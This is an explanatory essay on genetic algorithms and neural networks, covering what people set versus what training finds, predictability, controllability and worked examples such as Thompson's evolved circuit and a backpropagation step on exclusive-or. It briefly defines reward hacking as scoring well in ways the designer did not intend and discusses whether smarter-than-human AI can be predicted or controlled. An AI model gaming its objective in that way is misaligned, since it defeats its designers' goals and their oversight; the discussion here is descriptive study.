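# Genetic algorithms and neural networks: what programmers set, what the system learns, and how far it can be predicted and controlled

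## What programmers set and what the search finds

Genetic algorithms and artificial neural networks are two ways to have a computer find a solution that nobody wrote down. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, and breeds new candidates from the best by recombination (joining parts of two parents) and random change. Each candidate is encoded as a genome, a string of bits or numbers. A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units, and each connection between units has an adjustable number called a weight.

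People who use genetic algorithms or neural networks choose the goal and the form a solution may take, and leave the details to an automatic search. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) follows this division when it defines an AI system as one that generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". How far people can predict and control the result depends first on which parts they set and which parts the search finds.

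### A rule written by hand and a rule found by search

Recognising handwritten digits is a common first exercise. The computer receives a scanned digit of 28 by 28 pixels as 784 numbers, from 0 for a white pixel to 1 for a black one, and the program has to answer with one of the ten digits. A programmer writing the rule by hand might start by noting that a 9 has a loop at the top and a vertical stroke at the bottom right. But some people's loops do not close, and some strokes lean or curl, so the rule needs more and more exceptions. The online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, in its chapter *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, treats writing such rules as close to hopeless. A much cruder rule measures how dark the whole image is and answers with the digit whose average darkness is closest. It gets 2,225 of 10,000 test images right, compared with about 1,000 for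 random guessing.

The chapter's main program is 74 lines long, and none of them describes the loops or strokes that make up a digit. The program sets up a network with 784 input units, a middle layer of 30 and an output layer of 10, one per digit, and gives every weight a random starting value. It then works through 50,000 images with their correct answers, ten at a time. After each ten, it changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the network's error. This procedure is called gradient descent, and it uses backpropagation to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. After one pass through the images, the network read 9,129 of the 10,000 test digits correctly. Its best result, near the end of thirty passes, was 9,542. Nobody wrote the rule the network uses to recognize digits, which is somewhere in the weights and can't be worked out from the 74 lines alone.

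### The two meanings of "parameter"

In machine learning, "parameter" usually means a number inside the system that the search sets, whereas in ordinary programming it means a value that a person gives to a piece of code. The parameters of a neural network are its weights and its biases, which are offsets, one for each unit. The digit reader has 23,860 parameters, all set by the search: 784 × 30 weights leading into its middle layer, 30 × 10 weights leading out of it, and 40 biases.

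The choices that people make before the run are called hyperparameters, or settings. For the digit reader, they include the number of layers and units, the number of passes through the examples (30 epochs), the number of examples per adjustment (10) and the learning rate, which scales the size of each adjustment (3.0). A comment in the 74-line program calls the epochs and learning rate "parameters", while the surrounding text of *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* calls them hyper-parameters, so it is easy to see why newcomers confuse the two words. The claim that programmers set a neural network's parameters is true if the word has its older sense of settings, but false in the sense relevant here, which is the values the network learns.

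Settings strongly affect the result but control it only coarsely. With a learning rate of 100, the same network ended with 982 correct digits out of 10,000, no better than guessing. With a rate of 0.001, a network with 100 middle units had reached only 2,142 after thirty passes. But the learning rate acts on all the weights at once, so a programmer cannot use it to give a particular weight a particular value. People don't always pick the settings themselves. Stanford HAI's *What is a Hyperparameter?* notes that optimisation techniques can also choose them, in which case people set the range of values to try and the score used to compare the results.

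| What has to be settled | Who or what settles it | In a genetic algorithm | In a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | People | Fitness, a score for each candidate | Loss, a measure of error on the examples |
| Form of a solution | People | How a genome encodes a candidate | Layers, units and connections |
| Material for scoring | People | Test problems or a simulation | Training examples, often with correct answers |
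| Other settings | People, sometimes through a second search | Population size, rate of random change, rule for choosing parents | Learning rate, examples per adjustment, number of epochs |
| Random choices | The seed, which people can fix | First population, pairing of parents, place of each change | Starting weights, order of examples |
| Content of the solution | The search | The values in the genomes that survive | The weights and biases |

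The columns can overlap. A genome may encode the weights of a network. An evolution strategy, a relative of the genetic algorithm, randomly perturbs all the parameters many times and moves them towards the perturbations that scored best. In both cases, the search still determines what goes in the last row.

In Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, compared a network to a box with millions of knobs. The same article says neural nets "essentially program themselves". This gives the network too much credit and understates its makers' responsibility, since people fill nearly every row in the table before the last one.

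### Objective, training, generalisation and seed

The objective is the number that the search tries to improve. It goes by the name of fitness in a genetic algorithm, loss in network training, and reward in reinforcement learning, where a system acts and receives a score for what it did. The digit reader's loss is

C = (1/2n) Σ ‖y − a‖²

Here *a* is the ten numbers the network outputs for an image, and *y* is the ten it should have output (for a 6, a one in the seventh place and zeros elsewhere). The formula squares the differences, adds them up for each image, and takes half the average over all *n* training images.

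People want the network to read as many digits correctly as possible, but they train it to minimise a smooth loss that stands in for that count. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves the count unchanged, so the count gives gradient descent no direction to move in. The substitute works well for this task. In other tasks, the difference between the substitute and the designer's goal makes reward hacking possible, which means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend.

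In training, the search adjusts the parameters using the examples. Generalisation is how the resulting system behaves on other inputs. Makers usually care about generalisation, since they already have the answers to the training examples. For this reason, ISO/IEC specify that test data must not overlap with training data. The digit collection goes further by taking its test images from 250 writers who contributed no training images. But both groups of writers were American census employees and high-school students, so a good test score is weaker evidence about anyone else's handwriting.

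A seed is the number from which a computer derives the random choices of a run. The same code, data and seed, on the same hardware and software, will normally produce exactly the same weights. A different seed changes the starting weights and the order of the examples, so it produces a different network. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* reports accuracies from the best of three runs. Readers who repeated the experiment with 100 middle units reported that results varied considerably and that some runs were clearly worse.

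### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People who call such systems unpredictable may mean that it is hard to predict which system a run will produce or what that system will do with a new input, or that it is hard to explain the system's behavior.

Nobody can say before the run what the resulting 23,860 numbers will be. The same is true, on a far larger scale, of a large language model, a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text and usually train further to follow instructions (further training on a narrower objective is called fine-tuning). According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, its parameters can number in the billions or trillions, and researchers start from random values because they cannot tell beforehand which would work. They can still predict less detailed results, such as accuracy. Anyone who repeats the digit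 run with the same settings can expect a network that reads roughly 95 digits in 100 correctly, whatever its weights turn out to be.

Once the system exists, its response to any single input is easy to find by running it. This is not enough when there are too many possible inputs to try, or when a wrong response does harm. One alternative is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. Another is statistical prediction, which requires much less. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) illustrated it with the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print for π, but it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an observer would find the two machines very hard to tell apart.

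The distinction between exact and statistical prediction also limits a stronger claim. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even with full knowledge of its final goals. The proof, which *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reproduces, is by contradiction. A person who could predict all the system's decisions could make the same decisions, and would then be as smart as the system, which is by definition smarter than any person. The argument has some force against complete prediction by unaided thought, but none against partial forecasts. A weak chess player can be sure that a grandmaster will beat him without foreseeing a single move, and *On Controllability of AI* allows for better-than-random statistical prediction. The argument also doesn't apply to a digit reader,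 whose errors are hard to foresee even though it is less intelligent than a person.

Researchers can answer the other two questions about a system and still not know why it responds as it does. They can read every parameter of a language model and record the activity of every internal component for a given prompt, but Quanta Magazine writes that the numbers "don't add up to an explanation". Interpretability is the study of the computation inside a trained network. In 2016, AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled everyone watching. The robot ethicist Alan Winfield told Scientific American the following year that people still could not explain it. The digit reader is a milder case, since researchers don't know its method but know well how often it succeeds.

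A training run can be fully deterministic and still unpredictable to the people who started it. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that followed fixed rules to answer any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number. His challenge concerned an observer who saw only the replies. The people who start a training run know much more, since they have the code, the data and the seed. In principle these determine everything, but working out the result takes an enormous number of steps, which the run itself carries out. For some programs, nobody can know the outcome without running them.

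### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

Ada Lovelace gave the classic statement of the opposite view in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She denied that the engine could come up with anything of its own: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." But she did not mean that people must know the result beforehand, and she pointed out in the same notes that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, as long as somebody knew the series of operations.

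Following the physicist Douglas Hartree, Turing replied that the evidence available to Lovelace gave her no reason to believe that machines could learn, but did not show that it was impossible. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that could learn.

Turing then took up a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated hastily or not at all. This reply is weaker than it looks, since he would have been surprised less often if he had been more careful. But he drew a sound point from it, that the objection wrongly assumes we see all the consequences of a fact as soon as we learn it. A programmer may know every line of a program without knowing what the lines will do together.

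Turing gave his best answer in his discussion of learning machines. He estimated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write, by hand, a program that could converse competently. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed building a simple "child" machine and teaching it. He compared the search for a good child machine to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to the hereditary material, changes to it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected some readers to find it paradoxical that a machine with fixed rules could change its rules. He answered that the fixed rules describe how the machine reacts to whatever happens to it, and that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules. Similarly, the 74 lines are fixed, and learning changes only the 23,860 numbers.

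Turing remarked that the teacher therefore "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer aims to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Lovelace's sentence remains true of every neural network if her "order" covers the learning procedure, but it is false of the digit reader if "order" has to cover the rule that the procedure finds. Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel later disagreed about what this means for human control.

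### Control is a separate question

Controllability is the degree to which people can make a system do what they want, keep it within limits, and correct or stop it. Engineers use a narrower definition. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines it as the property that allows a controller, who may be a human or another external agent, to intervene in the system's functioning. Under this standard, a controllable system must present its state to the controller in a form that makes control possible, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. A system can meet both conditions even if no one foresaw what it would do.

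People can control a system without being able to predict everything it will do. Suppose a post office sorts letters with a network like the digit reader. The staff cannot say which envelopes it will misread tomorrow, but they can still control it if it displays each reading, has a working stop switch and lets a clerk redirect letters. Tides can be predicted years ahead with printed tables, but nobody can hold them back. Software can also be predictable but out of control. ISO/IEC class a system as out of control when it is in an unsafe state and cannot receive or execute feasible instructions. A program stuck in a simple loop may fit that description even though its next step is easy to predict.

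The standard recommends controllability particularly for systems whose techniques cannot provide full explainability or verifiable behaviour. Being able to intervene makes up for some of the missing knowledge, but not all of it. Displaying the system's state helps only if the operator can tell a good state from a bad one, and a stop switch helps only if somebody sees the need for it in time. A clerk has time to deal with a misread envelope, but when a system can do its damage within a second, the operator has to rely on predicting its behaviour.

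## Setting up and running a genetic algorithm

John Holland and his students at the University of Michigan developed genetic algorithms in the 1960s and 1970s. *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) describes the simple version that most later ones build on. It starts from random genomes, and each new set of offspring replaces the whole population. Recombination is usually called crossover, and random change is usually called mutation. One round of scoring and breeding is a generation, and a run usually lasts 50 to 500 generations, sometimes many more.

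Before the first generation, the programmer has to choose an encoding, a fitness function, a population size, a way of selecting parents, rates for crossover and mutation, and a rule for stopping. Mitchell notes that success often depends greatly on such details. No theory gives the right values for a new problem, so people start from rules of thumb and adjust them when a run goes badly.

### Encoding and fitness

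The encoding determines how a genome translates into a candidate solution. Mitchell gives the example of a robot that has to get from an entrance to an exit in at most 100 moves. Each move is forward, backward, left or right, which takes two bits, so a genome has 200 bits. This encoding is convenient because every 200-bit string is a possible route, so crossover and mutation always produce a valid one.

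Not every quantity fits a binary encoding exactly. Whitley (1994), in *A genetic algorithm tutorial*, considers one with exactly 1,200 possible values. Ten bits are too few, and eleven give 2,048 patterns, 848 more than needed. The programmer can give the extra patterns the worst possible score or use them as second patterns for some of the values. Signs of a poor encoding are many offspring that don't decode into anything usable, or a best solution that stays crude because the genome has too few bits to express a finer one. No run can return a solution that the encoding can't represent.

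The fitness function scores the candidates. Whitley distinguishes this score from fitness in the strict sense, which is a candidate's expected number of copies given the current population. In the standard version, this number is the candidate's score divided by the population's average score. A candidate with a score of 5 gets 1.25 expected copies when the average is 4, but only one when the average is 5.

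A good fitness function gives partial credit. If only a complete solution scores anything, nearly every random genome gets zero, so selection has no basis for choosing among them and the best score stays flat from the first generation. The function must also be quick to compute. Whitley points out that if one evaluation takes an hour, 10,000 of them take more than a year, which is only enough for about 50 generations of 200 candidates.

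The conditions of the test matter as much as the formula. The political scientist Robert Axelrod evolved strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect on every turn. In his first experiment, which Mitchell recounts, he scored each strategy by its results against eight fixed opponents. Most of the evolved strategies resembled tit for tat, the simple rule of copying the opponent's last move, which had won two tournaments among human entries. Some scored substantially higher than tit for tat, but they did so by exploiting weaknesses in several of the eight opponents, and might have done badly against others. Axelrod then had the strategies play one another instead. Cooperation first died out and then, after 10 to 20 generations, spread through the population. He had changed only the opponents. (Reward hacking is a separate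 problem.)

### Population size and selection

A large population holds more variety, but each generation requires more evaluations. In a random population, a pattern of three particular bits appears in about one string in eight, so a population of 50 contains about six examples of it. With only four strings of eight bits, there is a 40% chance that some position has no 1 in any string, and crossover cannot supply a value that no parent has. A population that is too small tends to converge prematurely, meaning that its strings become nearly identical while the best score is still poor.

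Selection is usually pictured as a roulette wheel on which each candidate has a slice proportional to its score. The program spins the wheel once for each parent it needs. Weak candidates have some chance of being picked, which preserves variety, but the results are noisy. Whitley describes a less noisy method that places equally spaced pointers around the wheel and picks all the parents with one spin.

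If selection is too strong, the descendants of one early winner soon fill the population, and if it is too weak, good candidates have hardly more offspring than bad ones. Selection in proportion to score weakens as a run goes on, because a candidate with 6 points gets three times as many expected offspring as one with 2, but a candidate with 99 points gets almost the same number as one with 97. The best score then stalls even though the population still contains useful differences. Programmers can correct this by subtracting the worst score from all the others, or by selecting on rank. Many also copy the best candidate unchanged into the next generation, a precaution called elitism.

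### Crossover, mutation and stopping

In one-point crossover, the program cuts both parents at the same random place and swaps the ends. Cutting 10000100 and 11111111 after the third bit gives 10011111 and 11100100. Crossover is used because it can combine good parts that arose in different candidates, but it can also break those parts up. An eight-bit string has seven places to cut, so a random cut separates a given pair of neighbouring bits one time in seven, but always separates the first bit from the last. It therefore helps to place bits that work together side by side in the encoding.

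Uniform crossover takes each bit from either parent at random, so it separates any two bits half the time. It should do worse according to the usual theory, but Whitley reports that several researchers sometimes found it better. One suggested explanation is that its greater disruption counteracts the lack of variety in small populations. Any form of crossover produces nothing new once the parents are identical.

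Mutation can then bring back values that the population has lost. Rates are typically below 1% per bit. With too little mutation, a converged population stays where it is, while too much makes offspring lose what made their parents good. If every bit has a 50% chance of flipping, the offspring are random strings. Some programs flip the chosen bit and others redraw it at random, which changes it only half the time, so a mutation rate copied from one kind of program to the other will be off by a factor of two.

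Mitchell, in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, uses a fitness landscape to explain how a genetic algorithm gets stuck. Each genome is a place on the map, its neighbours differ from it by one bit, and its height is its score. At a local peak, every small step leads down, although there may be higher ground elsewhere. A population gathered on a local peak looks much the same in the records as one that has found the best solution.

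This makes it hard to choose a stopping rule. A target score works if people know what score is possible. A fixed number of generations makes the computing time predictable but may end a run just before an improvement. Stopping after a long period without progress saves computing time, but the run might still have improved. Researchers often repeat a run with many different seeds and report averages.

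### One generation by hand

Suppose the score is the number of ones in an eight-bit string, and the starting population has four strings. The crossover rate is 0.7 per pair and the mutation rate 0.01 per bit. The scores add up to 16, so the average is 4. The last column gives one possible result of four spins of the wheel.

| String | Ones | Share of the wheel | Expected copies | Copies drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
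| A: 01000001 | 2 | 12.5% | 0.50 | 0 |
| B: 00101010 | 3 | 18.75% | 0.75 | 1 |
| C: 11010110 | 5 | 31.25% | 1.25 | 1 |
| D: 10111101 | 6 | 37.5% | 1.50 | 2 |

The number of copies drawn can differ quite a lot from the expected number. TJHSST's *Sample Trace of the Genetic Algorithm* includes a similar exercise from David Goldberg's work, in which a string with 0.58 expected copies receives one.

The program now pairs C with D and B with the second copy of D. It crosses the first pair after the second bit:

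- 11|010110 and 10|111101 become 11111101 (seven ones) and 10010110 (four ones).

With a crossover rate of 0.7, about three pairs in ten do not cross over. Suppose the second pair, B and D, is one of them, so both are copied unchanged. The four offspring have 32 bits in total, so a mutation rate of 0.01 per bit gives an average of about one mutation every three generations. Suppose one happens in this generation and flips the last bit of B's copy, changing 00101010 to 00101011.

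The new population is 11111101, 10010110, 00101011 and 10111101, with scores of 7, 4, 4 and 6. The average rose from 4 to 5.25. Selection accounts for most of the gain, because the chosen parents already averaged 5. Crossover left the total number of ones unchanged but distributed them unevenly, which produced the best string so far. Mutation added a single one. If the program crosses 11111101 with 00101011 after the sixth bit, one of the offspring will be 11111111, the perfect string.

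Selection could also lose the best string. That string has a third of the wheel, so the chance that all four spins miss it is (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. It is also the only string with a 1 in the second position, so if it disappears, only mutation can restore that 1. Elitism would prevent this loss with almost no drawback.

### Holland's schema theorem

To explain why this procedure might work, Holland looked at patterns shared by many strings, which he called schemata. A schema is a template of ones, zeros and asterisks, where an asterisk matches either value. The schema `11******` matches every eight-bit string that starts with two ones. Its order *o* is the number of specified bits (here 2), and its defining length *d* is the distance between the first and last specified bits (here 1).

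The theorem gives a lower bound on the number of copies that a schema can expect in the next generation. In Mitchell's notation, slightly simplified, it is

E[N(t + 1)] ≥ N(t) × (û / F̄) × [1 − p_c · d / (L − 1)] × (1 − p_m)^o

Here N(t) is the current number of copies of the pattern, û is the average fitness of the strings that contain it, F̄ is that of the whole population, and L is the length of a string. p_c and p_m are the crossover and mutation rates. The first fraction gives the gain from selection. The square bracket accounts for crossover cuts that fall inside the pattern, and the last factor is the chance that mutation leaves all the pattern's specified bits unchanged.

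Take a pattern of two adjacent bits in an eight-bit string, with 10 copies and a fitness of 1.2 times the average. With a crossover rate of 0.7, the chance of a cut between the two bits is 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1. With a mutation rate of 0.01, the chance of losing one of them to mutation is about 0.02. Adding the two losses gives

10 × 1.2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.02) = 10.56

expected copies at least. Mitchell's version multiplies the chances of survival instead and gives 10.59, a slightly tighter bound. If the two bits sit at opposite ends of the string, the crossover loss rises to 0.7 and the theorem guarantees only 3.36 copies. Short patterns with few specified bits and above-average fitness therefore have the best guarantee, and as long as they keep their advantage, their numbers grow exponentially.

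Patterns soon lose this advantage as the population improves. In the ones-counting problem, random strings average four ones, while those with ones in two given positions average five, an advantage of 1.25. Once the whole population averages seven ones, the advantage is at most 8/7, or about 1.14, because no string can score more than eight. Given the losses above, a pattern needs an advantage of just under 1.14 for the theorem to guarantee any growth.

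Whitley points out that the theorem covers only one generation ahead. It ignores the new copies that crossover creates and overstates the losses. After the first generation or two, the strings that contain a pattern are no longer a random sample, so the pattern's average fitness in the population may differ greatly from its starting value. A forecast over many generations would need to follow all the other patterns too. The theorem also gives only the expected number of copies of a pattern, so it doesn't predict which complete string will win.

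Researchers have built exact models with one equation for each possible string. But the equations have more terms than there are strings, and Whitley puts the practical limit at about 15 bits, or 32,768 strings. A computer can check that many candidates directly, so exact forecasts are available mainly for problems that don't need a genetic algorithm.

### The dispute over building blocks

The schema theorem shows how selection can preserve good short patterns. According to the building-block hypothesis, a genetic algorithm works by combining these patterns into longer, better ones. Supporters of the hypothesis also pointed out that each string contains many patterns, so scoring a modest population tests far more patterns than strings. An early estimate of the number of patterns tested was roughly the cube of the population size. Whitley replied that the calculation shows only how many patterns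 a suitable population contains, and gives little indication of whether the search uses them well.

Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, describe a test that should have favoured the hypothesis. Their "Royal Road" function divides a 64-bit string into eight blocks of eight bits. Each block adds 8 points to the score if all its bits are ones, and 0 otherwise. They compared a genetic algorithm with a hill climber that repeatedly flips one random bit in a single string and keeps the change unless the score falls.

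Over 200 runs, the genetic algorithm needed 61,334 evaluations on average to find the perfect string, while the hill climber needed 6,179. Two other kinds of hill climber never found it within 256,000 evaluations, so the result also depended on the type of hill climber.

The main problem was "hitchhiking". When a string completed a block, its high score made its descendants spread quickly, and they carried its zeros in other positions along with them. Good values in those positions disappeared from the population before they could form blocks.

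The hill climber's time was easy to predict. Finding one block takes about 301 evaluations, and later blocks take longer because more of the flips fall inside blocks that are already complete. The predicted total is 301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or 6,549 evaluations, close to the measured 6,179. Mitchell and colleagues then calculated that an idealised genetic algorithm, which recognises every useful block and saves it at once, would need only about 700 evaluations. No real program can do this, because it would have to know in advance which patterns matter, but the calculation shows how much combining blocks could gain if none were lost.

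To approach this ideal, a real genetic algorithm needs a large enough population and slow enough selection to prevent hitchhiking, but selection must also be strong enough to keep good blocks. It needs enough mutation to maintain variety, even though mutation damages finished blocks. On a revised 128-bit function designed to balance these demands, the genetic algorithm reached the third of four levels about twice as often as the hill climber, and much faster. Neither completed the fourth level within a million evaluations, and Mitchell and colleagues called the results preliminary.

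Thornton (1999), in *The Building Block Fallacy*, argued that such failures were predictable from Holland's own analysis. Under Holland's schema theorem, crossover breaks long patterns more often, and blocks grow longer as they combine. Belding (2001), in *Potholes on the Royal Road*, still called the building block hypothesis controversial and noted that people continued to use it to justify claims about evolutionary algorithms. Whitley had already observed that mutation without crossover often searches fairly well.

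The Royal Road results show that a genetic algorithm does not reliably exploit building blocks whenever a problem has them, though it may still do so on some problems. Before crediting crossover with a success, a programmer should at least run a simple hill climber on the same problem.

### Thompson's circuit

The best-known example of an unexpected evolved design is a circuit that Thompson evolved on a real chip rather than in simulation, described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). The chip was a field-programmable gate array, which contains a grid of small logic cells. A computer can change what each cell does and which neighbours it connects to. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells.

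The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, ideally by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this trivial, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any components outside the chip. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the waves the circuit had to time, and many people thought the task was impossible.

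He made the usual choices as follows:

| Choice | Thompson's setting |
|---|---|
| Encoding | 1,800 bits, copied directly into the chip's configuration memory |
| Population | 50, random at the start |
| Selection | By rank, with the best candidate copied unchanged; the best could expect twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one |
| Crossover | One-point, with probability 0.7 |
| Mutation | 2.7 expected changes per genome, or 0.15% per bit |
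| Length of run | 5,000 generations |

The direct encoding was safe because no setting of the cells could damage the chip. The run made about 250,000 evaluations in a space of 2¹⁸⁰⁰ (roughly 10⁵⁴²) possible configurations. Each evaluation took five seconds, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

For each evaluation, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An integrator added up the circuit's output voltage over each burst *t* to give a reading i_t. The score was

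fitness = (1/10) · | k₁ · Σ i_t (1 kHz bursts) − k₂ · Σ i_t (10 kHz bursts) |

with k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973. The formula rewards any difference between the average outputs for the two tones. Because of the absolute value, it doesn't matter which tone gives the high voltage, and this leaves more solutions to find.

Thompson had to fix two problems with the scoring. His earlier experiments measured only whether the output was above or below the threshold that separates a logical 1 from a 0, and they failed because small improvements did not raise the score. The second problem was that circuits that merely passed their input to their output scored slightly above zero, because of small errors in measuring the waves, and the search got stuck on them. He set the constants k₁ and k₂ so that these useless circuits would score zero.

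The best circuit in the first population produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one was basically copying its input to its output. Progress was clear by generation 650, and around generation 1,400 a rougher response that distinguished both tones replaced a neat response to only one. At generation 2,550 the output contained waveforms that Thompson thought would look absurd to a digital designer. The last stray spikes disappeared at about generation 4,100, and another thousand generations brought no visible change. Stopping the run after a few hundred generations would have seemed to prove the sceptics right.

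Thompson then tested which parts of the circuit mattered. He first removed every cell with no wired path to the output, which left about half of the connections and cells. He then fixed the outputs of individual cells at constant values and kept each change that did not impair the circuit. Only 32 cells had to remain free.

Some of those 32 cells had no path to the output through the normal wiring. Fixing one of them, in the lower right of the working area, severely damaged the circuit's performance, even though its function output was not connected to anything. Fixing others caused stray pulses or a short delay. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

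Human designers avoid such effects by dividing a circuit into parts, restricting how the parts interact and usually synchronising them with a clock. These restrictions let people understand the design on paper. Thompson deliberately left them out, and the fitness function rewarded only correct output. The logic gates could therefore work as continuous analogue components, with behaviour that the chip's designers had meant to exclude. The circuit was very small for its task, but its logic diagram does not explain how it works.

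The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. During the run, the chip's temperature stayed within about 5°C of 31.2°C, and the final circuit worked perfectly across that 10°C range. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43.0°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At both temperatures the circuit made errors on one of the tones. This is understandable, since it could measure time only by the behaviour of its own components, which changes with temperature.

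He next loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and after 100 more generations the population again had a perfect circuit. When he moved this new population back to the original region, the top circuit again lost fitness and another one performed perfectly. It was therefore useful to keep the whole population and not just the best circuit.

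Thompson proposed evolving later circuits on about ten chips at once, taken from different batches and run at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a candidate would have to work on all of them to score well. He said this might not succeed, because no test could cover every combination of conditions. His paper describes one successful run, so it is hard to say how often other seeds would have produced a working circuit.

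### NASA's evolved antenna

A genetic search can produce a design reliable enough to use when people can write down the requirements and test designs against them. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved a radio antenna for Space Technology 5, a NASA mission of three small satellites. They chose the general type of antenna, and the genome held instructions for building it, such as adding a piece of wire or turning by a certain angle. A simulator calculated how each design would perform. The fitness function combined the signal strength in the required directions with how well the antenna matched the radio's circuits.

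The first design had four identical arms and met the original requirements. While it was being tested for flight, the mission's orbit changed, and the antenna now also had to cover the point directly overhead. No antenna with this four-way symmetry could do that, so running the search longer would not have helped. The team changed the encoding to a single arm without branches, revised the fitness function and evolved a new design. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* adds that two algorithms with different encodings each produced a new antenna within a month, and that NASA approved one of them for the mission.

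The satellites launched on 22 March 2006, each with the evolved antenna as one of its two antennas. The team that evolved the antenna reported that, in measurements on a model of the satellite, efficiency was 38% with two conventional antennas, 80% with one of each kind, and 93% with two evolved ones. The team also reported that designing and fabricating the evolved antenna took three person-months, compared with about five for the conventional one. According to SpaceNews, the computer took about ten hours to produce the initial design.

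The result was a wire bent into an unusual shape, and nobody had to explain each bend before approving it. Engineers tested the finished antenna in an anechoic chamber, which absorbs radio reflections, and confirmed that it met the mission's written requirements.

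## Setting up and training a neural network

A genetic algorithm is guided only by scores, which show that one genome did better than another but not which bits made the difference. Training a neural network uses more information. The network's calculations are smooth, so backpropagation can work out how much the error would change if any single weight moved slightly. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, showed how to do this for all the weights in one backward pass, which is no more complex than running the network forwards.

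### Units, layers and activation functions

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by the weight on that connection, adds up the results and its bias, and passes the total through a fixed function called the activation function. One common choice is the sigmoid,

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

which turns any total z into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 4.6 gives 0.99. Another choice is ReLU, which replaces negative totals with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, uses it for his first small networks.

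The activation function can't be a straight line. A weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so extra layers would add nothing. The function also needs a slope that gradient descent can follow. A unit that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold has a slope of zero on either side of the jump. The slope of the sigmoid is σ(1 − σ), where σ is the unit's output. It is greatest (0.25) when σ is 0.5 and almost zero when σ is close to 0 or 1.

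The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The units between the input and output layers are called hidden units, and the training examples don't specify what values they should take.

Exclusive-or is the classic problem that needs hidden units. The answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b could solve it, giving 1 when its total is positive and 0 when its total is negative. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), w₁ + b and w₂ + b must be positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be positive. For (0, 0) and (1, 1), b and w₁ + w₂ + b must be negative, so their sum, which is also w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be negative. No weights or bias can meet both conditions.

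### One training step on exclusive-or

This example uses a network with two inputs, two hidden units A and B, and one output unit. The hidden and output units use the sigmoid function. A has weights of 0.5 and −0.5 from the two inputs, B has weights of −0.5 and 0.5, and both have a bias of 0. The output unit has a weight of 0.5 from each hidden unit and a bias of −0.5. The training example is the input (1, 0) with target 1, and the learning rate is 1.

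In the forward pass, A's total is 0.5 and B's is −0.5, so A outputs 0.622 and B outputs 0.378. The output unit's total is 0.5 × 0.622 + 0.5 × 0.378 − 0.5 = 0, so the network outputs 0.500. The loss is half the squared error, ½ × (1 − 0.5)² = 0.125.

The backward pass starts at the output unit. Its error signal is the remaining error times the slope of its sigmoid:

δ = (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.125

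Each hidden unit's error signal is δ times its weight to the output and its own slope:

δ_A = 0.125 × 0.5 × 0.622 × 0.378 = 0.0147

B has the same error signal because its slope is 0.378 × 0.622. Each weight then changes by the product of the learning rate, the receiving unit's error signal, and the value sent along the connection. For a bias, that value is 1.

| Weight or bias | Before | Change | After |
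|---|---|---|---|
| A to output | 0.500 | 0.125 × 0.622 = 0.078 | 0.578 |
| B to output | 0.500 | 0.125 × 0.378 = 0.047 | 0.547 |
| Output bias | −0.500 | 0.125 × 1 = 0.125 | −0.375 |
| First input to A | 0.500 | 0.0147 × 1 = 0.015 | 0.515 |
| Bias of A | 0 | 0.0147 × 1 = 0.015 | 0.015 |
| First input to B | −0.500 | 0.0147 × 1 = 0.015 | −0.485 |
| Bias of B | 0 | 0.0147 × 1 = 0.015 | 0.015 |

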